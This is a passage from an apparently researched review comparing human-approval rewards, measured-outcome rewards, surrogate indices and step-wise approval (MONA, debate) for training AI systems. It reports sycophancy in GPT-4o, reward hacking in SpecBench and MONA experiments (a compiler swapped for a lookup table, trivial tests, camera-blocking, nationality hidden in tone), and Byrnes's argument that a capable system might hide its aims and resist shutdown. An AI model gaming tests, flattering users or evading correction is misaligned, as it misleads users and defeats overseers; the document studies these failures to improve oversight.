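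### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of user approval affecting a widely used model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also said that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the flattery worse.

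The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include one specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to invite some users to try updates early.

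OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. It also gives some support to human feedback, since the complaints that users made publicly within days were human judgments too. The failure was to rely on quick ratings of single answers and ignore the testers' more considered doubts. People could see the flattery as soon as they compared a few conversations, but a gradual loss of skill or of patience with friends would be much harder to notice and to connect with a particular update.

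Sycophancy was also hard to eliminate. OpenAI reported changes to reduce it in GPT-5 that August, but the model still flattered users substantially on ELEPHANT, a test of open-ended advice. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold.

Developers can also collect more careful judgments than thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering users, and kept the highest-scoring one. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model did not show the strong preference for such answers that the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it did not correct the problem either.

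### Evidence that approval and benefit agree

Conversations that people like are often good for them. Anthropic says that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The low rate of severe cases in Sharma and colleagues' data is consistent with this, though a conversation without warning signs did not necessarily help the person.

The evidence on loneliness is more direct. In *AI companions reduce loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching online videos. People who used a companion daily for a week continued to feel less lonely after each conversation. Feeling heard explained much of the effect.

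People's own reports are a good measure of loneliness, as they are of whether a joke is funny. But reports made now don't show whether AI companions will leave people less lonely after several years. Feeling heard may comfort someone tonight, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that it could also make their friends seem slightly disappointing. Both effects can occur together, and which one matters more may depend on whether the person has friends to talk to.

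People who know a subject well also often rate AI advice highly. In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice*, which had 210 participants in total, experts ranked AI answers above the most popular Reddit answers overall and for effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The high ratings for AI advice are encouraging because experts should be harder to impress than ordinary users. But the experts were still predicting how well the advice would work, and the studies did not follow anyone who took it.

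In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, approval and benefit sometimes rose together. People followed the AI's advice slightly more often when it had details about them (77.7% against 73.6%), and they had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. The details seem to have made the advice fit better, although even this group did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

### The case for "alignment myopia"

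Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that these are examples of a general problem they call "alignment myopia", which is training AI on what people prefer in the moment while paying too little attention to later consequences. In their view, the benefits of an answer, such as saved effort or comfort, are immediate and show up in ratings, but the harms build up over many conversations, so no rating of a single answer can capture them.

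They describe this pattern in four areas of life:

- **Thinking:** AI makes a task easier now, but people may lose skills they no longer practise.
- **Relationships:** It offers company and advice, but may make people less willing to put up with disagreement from friends.
- **Emotions:** It comforts people, but some may come to depend on it.
- **Identity and agency:** It can make people more confident, but they may start to trust their own judgment less.

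Denton and colleagues add that small changes in individuals could become large ones across a society. For example, if many people stop working problems out for themselves, they may contribute less to the knowledge that others rely on. A user's rating would not reflect this even if the user foresaw every effect on their own life.

The first part of the argument has good support, since several experiments found that people favour answers that agree with them. Support for the accumulating costs is much thinner, and none of it covers decades. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions within minutes, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz just as soon. De Freitas and colleagues followed people for a week, and the trials by Luettgau and Ibrahim lasted about three weeks. Sharma and colleagues had a year of ratings, but they examined each interaction separately and didn't follow individual users.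 The longest study that Denton and colleagues describe in any detail took a year, and found that cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost some of their expertise.

Denton and colleagues acknowledge that longer studies would be hard to interpret. People change jobs, friends and habits over several years, so it is hard to tell which changes an AI system caused, and harder still to link them to a particular way of answering. They also say training methods are only one cause of the risks they describe.

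A randomised trial could deal with some of this, but it would need about 400 people in each group to stay until the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction. The results might also come too late to be useful. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. By the end of a ten-year trial, the developer would have long since replaced the model being tested.

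Even perfect data would not settle whose idea of benefit should count. Denton and colleagues accept that training an AI for people's long-term good raises a problem of paternalism, because what users want can conflict with what someone else considers good for them. Ideas of a good life also differ between people and cultures. They do not want developers to ignore immediate preferences or to impose one fixed idea of welfare. For example, the young engineer who just wants working code may be making a mistake about her career, or she may have decided that Trio isn't worth learning.

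Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer a mode that aims at users' long-term well-being, and they would make it optional to avoid paternalism. In this mode, users could ask the AI to carry out a task, think it through with them or challenge them. The AI would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

This respects people's choices, but it may not reach those who would benefit most. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test, most people preferred the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the one that challenged them. But they were choosing a chatbot to talk to after three exchanges with each, and some might choose differently if they were deciding in advance what kind of help they wanted over the next year.

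## Rewarding measured results instead of judgments

Developers could reward AI systems for measured results instead of collecting better ratings. A system that tutors a language student would be rewarded when the student passes an exam, and one that works on a flood programme would be rewarded when the streets don't flood. Judges would not have to predict outcomes, and a system would get no reward just for writing a persuasive document.

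### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for rewarding measured results instead of judgments. They call the usual method "prejudgement" because an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. They argue that this limits the system's ability, since it can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

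Suppose the best way to protect the river town is to let the river flood some meadows upstream. Officials who trust only embankments would always rate that plan low, so an AI system trained on their ratings would learn not to propose it. A system rewarded for reducing measured flood damage could discover it.

Results in games and mathematics support the argument. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs, then generated 100 million more with the help of a proof-checking program. But a chess result and a checked proof are already close to ground truth. Silver and Sutton want to extend the approach to many other "grounded rewards", such as heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels.

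Grounded rewards can also come from people. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and that report should be a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe. The objection is therefore to feedback given before the consequences are known.

This approach still requires choosing which measurements count, and the proposal does so at two levels. At the first, a network takes in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. At the second, the user reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust how the network selects and combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

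Silver and Sutton argue that people could gradually correct a bad reward function this way. For example, a system that was making too many paperclips would change course when people showed concern. Silver and Sutton accept that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

The top level of the scheme is still human feedback, which people may give too early. If a student gives feedback every evening, the tutor's reward function may shift towards measurements that favour enjoyable lessons, even if the student later fails the exam.

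Some experimental evidence suggests that measured results provide information that a better judge can't. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent repeatedly revise its own work and tested each change on a simulated user that the agent could not access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A strong AI judge then read the full work, the changes and its own past verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

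The judge made no false acceptances on another task, where success or failure was visible in the work itself. This suggests that its earlier errors came mainly from a lack of information, not a lack of skill. However, the study was a small pilot, and its "real world" was another simulation.

### Byrnes's reply

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that systems that learn from experience could become very powerful, but argues that Silver and Sutton have not worked out how to give such a system a safe objective.

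His first objection is that a capable system could raise any of these measurements in ways nobody wants. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise forever. A system rewarded for good Spanish exam results five years from now could acquire money and bribe the examiner.

He then argues that adjusting the mixture would not help. Suppose the network can combine 100 measurements in any proportions. If every combination leads to disaster when maximised, the network cannot avoid disaster by choosing cleverly among them. Adding the user's happiness to the reward would give the system a reason to manipulate or force the user into showing happiness.

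Byrnes expects that, for a while, developers will still be able to correct a system by watching it misbehave, switching it off and changing the reward. But a system that plans well enough would treat such corrections as an obstacle, and might hide its aims until people could no longer stop it. A shorter-term goal, such as fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that made the proposal attractive.

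The second objection depends on the premise that every combination is dangerous. Byrnes supports this premise with examples and a challenge to propose a reward he can't exploit, but he doesn't prove it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted goods partly supports it, because even 100 measurements leave something out, but the theorem holds only under particular conditions. Byrnes thinks that a suitable reward function probably exists but that nobody has found it yet. Silver has said, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, that he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes and Silver disagree mainly about whether feedback during use is a promising start.

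For less powerful systems, waiting for the outcome is a more immediate problem. The town can't wait 20 years to reward the assistant, so training has to use something available sooner, such as simulated outcomes, rewards for intermediate steps, or an early result that people have measured in the real world.

### When an early result points the wrong way

A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome. Cancer trials, for example, may measure tumour size because survival takes too long to observe.

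A famous failure involved heart drugs. Heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors worried about these beats because they can develop into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. So it seemed that drugs that suppress them would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this on people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. It randomly assigned 755 of them to the drugs encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

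The researchers stopped both drugs early. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo, and the risk of death from a rhythm disturbance at 3.6 times. Yet the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of higher mortality.

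An AI system rewarded for reducing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs, even if it did not cheat and the heart monitors were perfectly accurate. The drugs improved the early measurement but also caused fatal rhythm disturbances.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules out such cases. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use a version that also takes account of people's characteristics before treatment. A surrogate passes if, once we know its value and those characteristics, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

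P(outcome, given surrogate, treatment and background) = P(outcome, given surrogate and background)

Suppose 10% of untreated patients with many extra heartbeats die within a year, but only 3% of those with few. If the criterion holds, a drug that leaves every patient with few extra beats should cut deaths to 3%. But if the drug also causes nine further deaths per 100 patients, 12% will die. Among patients with few extra beats, those on the drug die four times as often as untreated patients, so the surrogate fails.

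The same could happen with the town's embankment. Inspectors might look for seeping water during the first five years, because embankments that stay dry on the outside have usually lasted. If an AI system were rewarded when inspectors found no seepage, it could learn to recommend a lining that hides the seepage without stopping it. Inspection results might then fail to meet the criterion for the new design, even if they had met it for every earlier one.

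### Combining several early results

One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters later, so the surrogate index of Athey and colleagues combines several early measurements to predict the late outcome. It needs data from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the early results, and from older records that contain the same early results and the late outcome, but not the treatment.

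Their example is a school that wants to know whether smaller classes help pupils graduate. Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 1 point higher chance. The predicted effect on graduation is

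4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points

The method can also use more complicated predictions. In every case, it predicts the late outcome for each person in the experiment and compares the average prediction with and without the treatment. This gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** After allowing for background characteristics, who received the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have done anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
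- **Surrogacy:** The early results together meet the Prentice criterion.
- **Comparability:** The early results predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend. Smaller classes might raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure. This can't be detected from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

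Another problem is that a hidden cause, such as motivation, may raise both pupils' scores and their chances of graduating. Raising scores would then help less than the records suggest. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method to address this weakness.

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and tried to predict them using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. Its standard errors were also 35% smaller than those from the real long-term data, because the index leaves out chance variation unrelated to the early results.

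This was a favourable test because all four places ran the same programme in the same state. The researchers suggest building a library of indices that have worked across several studies of the same kind of programme.

Training estimates an effect and then uses the estimate to choose actions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested this at a company that cared about revenue over 18 months. Choosing actions to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing, but using a surrogate index worked better. Using the index also gave similar results to using actual 18-month revenue, although that comparison had little statistical power.

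### Whether AI training has suitable past cases

A surrogate index shortens the wait for new cases by using earlier cases whose long-run outcomes are already known. The earlier cases must resemble the new ones closely enough that early results predict long-run outcomes in the same way for both.

Software companies can link test results for old releases to the faults that users later reported. Similar evidence is harder to get for an AI language tutor. Schools can link exam results to what pupils did later, but those pupils learned mostly from human teachers. Finished homework may be a much worse sign of later ability when an AI system helped to write it.

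Engineers have records of old embankments, but these may be of little use for predicting how new designs will perform or what a changing climate will do. There are no past cases that show how today's AI companions affect friendships over ten years.

Training also makes old cases outdated. Every new policy is in effect a new treatment, and training favours the ones that raise the early measurement. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online platforms. Past experiments might show that changes that increase activity on day 7 also increase it on day 60. If a platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60.

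Their paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same type as those used to build it. They also agreed that validating one requires at least some long experiments. Developers who rewarded an early result would therefore have to keep following some people until the late outcome, and recheck the link between the two as the system changed.

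### From clicks to retention

Most experience with rewarding measured results comes from recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see. Clicks and likes are easy to count within a week, but companies care more about whether people still use the service months later. Sigerson and colleagues describe how companies try to predict this retention from short experiments.

Short-term results are usually a good guide to long-term ones. In 200 experiments at Netflix, launch decisions based on two weeks of results would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. Most of the experts did not consider reversals a common problem, and they found it hard to improve on measuring the desired outcome early.

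The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality checks from its ranking for some users, including one against clickbait | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
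| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

A system rewarded for the early effect would have made the wrong choice in all three cases. Such cases may be rare, but there is little public evidence on how often they occur. Companies usually end an experiment early when its effect is very large, so the long experiments are not a representative sample.

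Moving from clicks to retention therefore improves the surrogate, but retention is a business outcome. People may return to a service because it helps them, out of habit, or because their friends use it. An index could predict retention perfectly without showing why people return.

With AI companions, retention and benefit could even move in opposite directions. A company that rewards retention would score a lonely man who talks to his companion every night for a year above one who makes friends and cancels his subscription. The company could ask both men a year later whether the companion had helped. Their answers would measure something closer to benefit, but the training target would again be a human judgment, this time made in hindsight.

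### Tests that stand in for working software

Programming should be one of the best cases for rewarding measured results, because a computer can run a test in seconds. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined how well passing tests reflects what the customer asked for.

Researchers gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, which ranged from a program of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. They then ran hidden tests that used the same features in combination, as a user would. The specification required these combinations to work, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

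The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two pass rates, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper gives both figures). Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so the gap was large on some small tasks and small on some large ones.

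In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Instead, it stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure replaced that compiler with the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

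Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it couldn't use one operation to group the results of another. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but much of it probably reflects the difficulty of building large programs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits this explanation. The experiments used models from early 2026 or earlier, so the best current models would probably do better.

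More thorough visible tests had mixed effects. Adding tests of combined features reduced the gap between visible and hidden test scores from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. Human supervision did not guarantee complete test coverage either. A 186,000-line compiler that Claude had written under continuous human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. It failed hidden tests mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a large test suite that contained only valid programs.

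### Four ways to check an AI system's code

Developers can combine tests with other checks. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) compares four checks that it used to train its own models. The team assesses whether they can be used at scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and whether they still work when a model tries to exploit them. It argues that most existing methods meet only two of these three criteria. Human experts, for example, understand the intent and are hard to fool, but can't review millions of answers.

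| Check | Task | Main weakness | Result of using it in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests, plus a monitor for cheating | Repairing existing code | Models find leaked answers | Repairs without detected cheating rose from 40% to 61% |
| AI judge that watches a page in use | Building websites | Misses subtler qualities, such as polish | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' reactions during a conversation | Everyday programming | Users rarely say when they are pleased | Success on an internal test rose from 15% to 28% |
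| AI agent that examines the whole program | Building large programs | Often misjudges which program is best | Score rose from 21.6 to 23.5 with the same amount of data |

Without the monitor, models passed the tests while cheating in 29% of attempts, for example by looking up the original repair online. Training with the monitor reduced this to 0.6%. Both figures count only cheating that the monitor could recognise, which is also what training penalised, so some of the reduction may reflect cheating that the monitor missed, though the team regularly reviewed new attempts and added the tricks it found to the monitor.

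The website judge shows the advantage of checking how a page behaves when it is used. When judges looked only at code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. A judge that scored recordings of a program clicking through the page did not have this problem. The program followed a planned list of actions, so the check was still practical for training.

The user reactions came from the company's own senior engineers. After their first request, 20% of their messages expressed disapproval and only 3.5% approval. An AI model classified the messages, often from indirect signs such as an engineer repeating a request. The large improvement is encouraging for human feedback, because these engineers were responding to work they needed and could often see whether it had succeeded. But they probably knew much more about code than most people who use AI systems know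 about the advice they receive.

The fourth check was the least reliable. Given up to four programs for the same task, the AI agent picked the best one about two-thirds of the time. It sometimes repaired the code it was supposed to grade, or excused failed tests. Clearer instructions helped at first, but a longer list of rules made the agent worse. A model trained on all the available programs scored 24.8, slightly better than one trained only on the programs the agent approved, which were about half of them.

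*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays useful as a model improves, so developers have to keep improving the checks too. This resembles Christiano's hope for reward functions that improve along with the system. But all four checks score the work soon after the model finishes it. A repair that hides the symptom of a fault can pass the same tests as one that fixes the cause, and the difference may not matter until someone has to change the code a year later.

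## Judging single steps, and helping the judge

When measured results arrive too late to train on, developers can keep using human judges and make their job easier. They can ask judges to rate one step at a time, while preventing the system from working towards later rewards. They can also give judges AI assistants that find what a person would miss.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed the step-by-step approach in 2014. His "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly a human judge, Hugh, would rate each available action if he thought about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* similarly has the agent choose the action that its human operator would consider best "upon reflection".

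Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage under this rule. If Hugh rates carelessly, the agent acts carelessly, but it doesn't pursue a mistaken goal by every means available. The drawback is that the agent takes an action only if both it and Hugh think the action is good, so the less capable of the two limits how well the agent performs. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

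As with the driving rewards, Hugh's ratings need to show how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent drives across, because the ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

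An agent that maximises the rating Hugh will give later has a reason to deceive or brainwash him. But if the present Hugh rates each plan before the agent acts on it, he will reject a plan to brainwash him. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, takes this distinction from Abram Demski, along with two problems for rating plans in advance. The real Hugh can't rate the billions of plans an AI system might consider, so a learned imitation has to do it, and the imitation may differ from him. The imitation also knows only what Hugh knows, so it can't assess a plan based on physics he has never heard of.

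Byrnes thinks human pride shows that the idea can work in a capable mind. A man may be proud of his honesty because someone he admires values it. He usually won't trick that person into thinking he is honest, because the thought of what they would say puts him off the plan. Byrnes doesn't know whether this leads to a safe design for AI.

### MONA's training rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for everything that follows:

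credit = reward now + expected sum of later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgment:

credit = reward now + approval

Approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training works as follows:

1. The system carries out a whole task, such as writing tests for a program and then the program itself.
2. Software cuts the record into single steps.
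3. The judge, or a model standing in for the judge, rates each step without using what it led to.
4. Training makes each step more or less likely according to that step's own reward and approval.

Suppose an AI system runs the river town's flood programme and receives a reward for low readings on the gauge. Its first step is to decide where to put the gauge.

| First step | Officials' approval | Later reward | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
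|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gauge where it is | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Move it to a spot where readings are lower | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The system learns to move the gauge under ordinary training and to leave it alone under MONA. This works even if the officials don't suspect a trick, as long as they see no particular benefit in moving the gauge.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary training gives a system an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the immediate result of an action and the reward and approval the action receives. A system trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the judge about the current step.

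Approvals can express value rather than reward without doing harm, because training never adds them together. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the return an expert would collect after the step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. If approval equals the return from the best possible continuation, the system does as well as possible.

### Three experiments with the same rewards

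Rewarding single steps is already common. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents in *The Horizon Gap* and found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded by scoring each step. But most of these methods still add up the scores, which raises the question of whether the step scores or short-sighted training prevents cheating. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving short-sighted and ordinary training exactly the same rewards.

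In the first experiment, a small language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

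In the second, a model had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

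Ordinary training produced a model that scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

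The third was a small grid in which the system is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the system can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the original data. Ordinary training produced this cheat 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

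These results strongly support the narrow claim that removing later rewards removes the incentive to prepare a cheat. They are weaker evidence about realistic work, because the researchers built each environment around a known cheat and the language tasks had only two steps. In the grid, the researchers also calculated approval from a policy that already behaved perfectly.

### The forecast inside the approval

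MONA prevents a system from learning plans that the judge doesn't understand, whether those plans are bad or good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players later called the move brilliant, but they first thought it was a blunder, so a judge would probably not have approved it. Officials who trust only embankments would also reject the upstream meadows plan.

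Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most cheating and correct it. They expect MONA to become worthwhile when systems can cheat in ways that nobody notices.

Approval also still depends on a forecast. An official who underestimates the flood risk will approve steps towards the cheap plan, and MONA will train the system to take them. MONA does not narrow this gap in foresight, but it limits what a system can gain from it, because no step is rewarded for setting up a later one that the officials would misjudge.

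Judges might forecast better if they could see what a step led to, as in the training with simulated hindsight by Liang and colleagues, but this can also bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the idea on the loan task by giving the rewritten application to a separate, fixed model and basing the approval on its decision. The system learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to the "correct" decision. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could have the same effect. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the judge would approve the step without knowing why it would succeed.

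They conclude that foresight is the safer basis for training very capable systems. Liang and colleagues' results support hindsight instead, since feedback before the outcome rewarded false claims about televisions. The two findings are compatible because the systems differ in what they can control. A shopping chatbot can mislead a customer but can't change the television that arrives, so a customer who gives feedback afterwards can see that the claim was false. A system that controls the river gauge can change what the officials see afterwards, and so can tamper with the evidence they use to give feedback in hindsight.

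MONA doesn't help when the whole cheat fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. A flattering reply is also a single step, and so is a persuasive flood plan if the officials rate the finished document. Developers could divide the work into smaller steps, but the officials must still be able to assess each one.

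In a pilot, Heath tested what happens when an imperfect learned model supplies the approval in the grid. In the best run, the system never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. A system that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the pilot doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

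### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Judges need to understand what they are rating, whether it is a single step or a whole plan. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems could help judges by debating each other. Two systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, each trying to expose errors in what the other says. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning.

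Debate relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If one system claims that the ground under the embankment is firm, the other can point to the line in the soil survey that shows mud. The officials then have to check one line instead of the whole survey. In an idealised mathematical model, debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited computing power settle far harder questions than they could by checking a single argument.

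Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe a different form of help, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided, such as checking a survey against its borehole records. People then use these assistants to judge a harder task, and a system trained on those judgments can help them judge a harder one still. This requires each part of the checking to be easier than the task itself, which is plausible for a soil survey but not for a forecast of the town's budget in year 15.

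Debate seems to help judges who lack information that the debaters have, but the evidence that it improves judgment otherwise is much weaker. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For AI judges the figures were 76% and 48%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges in tasks of this kind, but gave mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

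A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find, which is a known weakness of debate. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The result is theoretical and assumes, among other things, that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the intermediate claims. The flood plan could easily violate that assumption, since the better choice changed when the chance of a gain from new building passed 37.5%.

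Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how well weaker AI models could oversee stronger ones in four games. They used a gap in general ability of 400 Elo points, which in chess would mean the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven. Even with the best chain of intermediate overseers, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in the other three games. The estimates extrapolate from simple games, but they suggest that an assistant's help becomes less reliable as the ability gap between the assistant and the system it checks widens.

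### How well AI models judge long tasks

Developers already use AI models to judge work that takes hundreds of steps. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these judges are. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then showed AI judges some recordings with the right instruction and some with the other instruction from the pair.

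A swapped recording shows competent, finished work that doesn't meet the request. In one, the instruction specifies a logo with a triangle, but the logo has a pentagon, and the judge has to notice this in a recording of 115 steps. The full set has 1,373 cases, and half of them have at least 121 steps.

The table gives results for the 528 harder cases. Judges either received the whole recording at once or used software tools to look through it.

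| Judge | Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, whole recording | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Guessing would average 50%. Tools helped GPT-5.5 a great deal but made Qwen worse, so giving a judge more ways to inspect the work doesn't always make it more accurate. The judges also made different mistakes. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected over a quarter of the correct work, while Qwen without tools accepted over a third of the wrong work.

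Such errors matter more when most attempts fail. If 200 of 1,000 attempts were correct and the other 800 were wrong in equally subtle ways, GPT-5.5 with tools would accept about 144 correct attempts and 80 wrong ones. More than a third of the attempts rewarded in training would then be wrong.

The judges were worst at spotting harmful side effects. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which someone finished the requested update but posted it to an organisation-wide channel.

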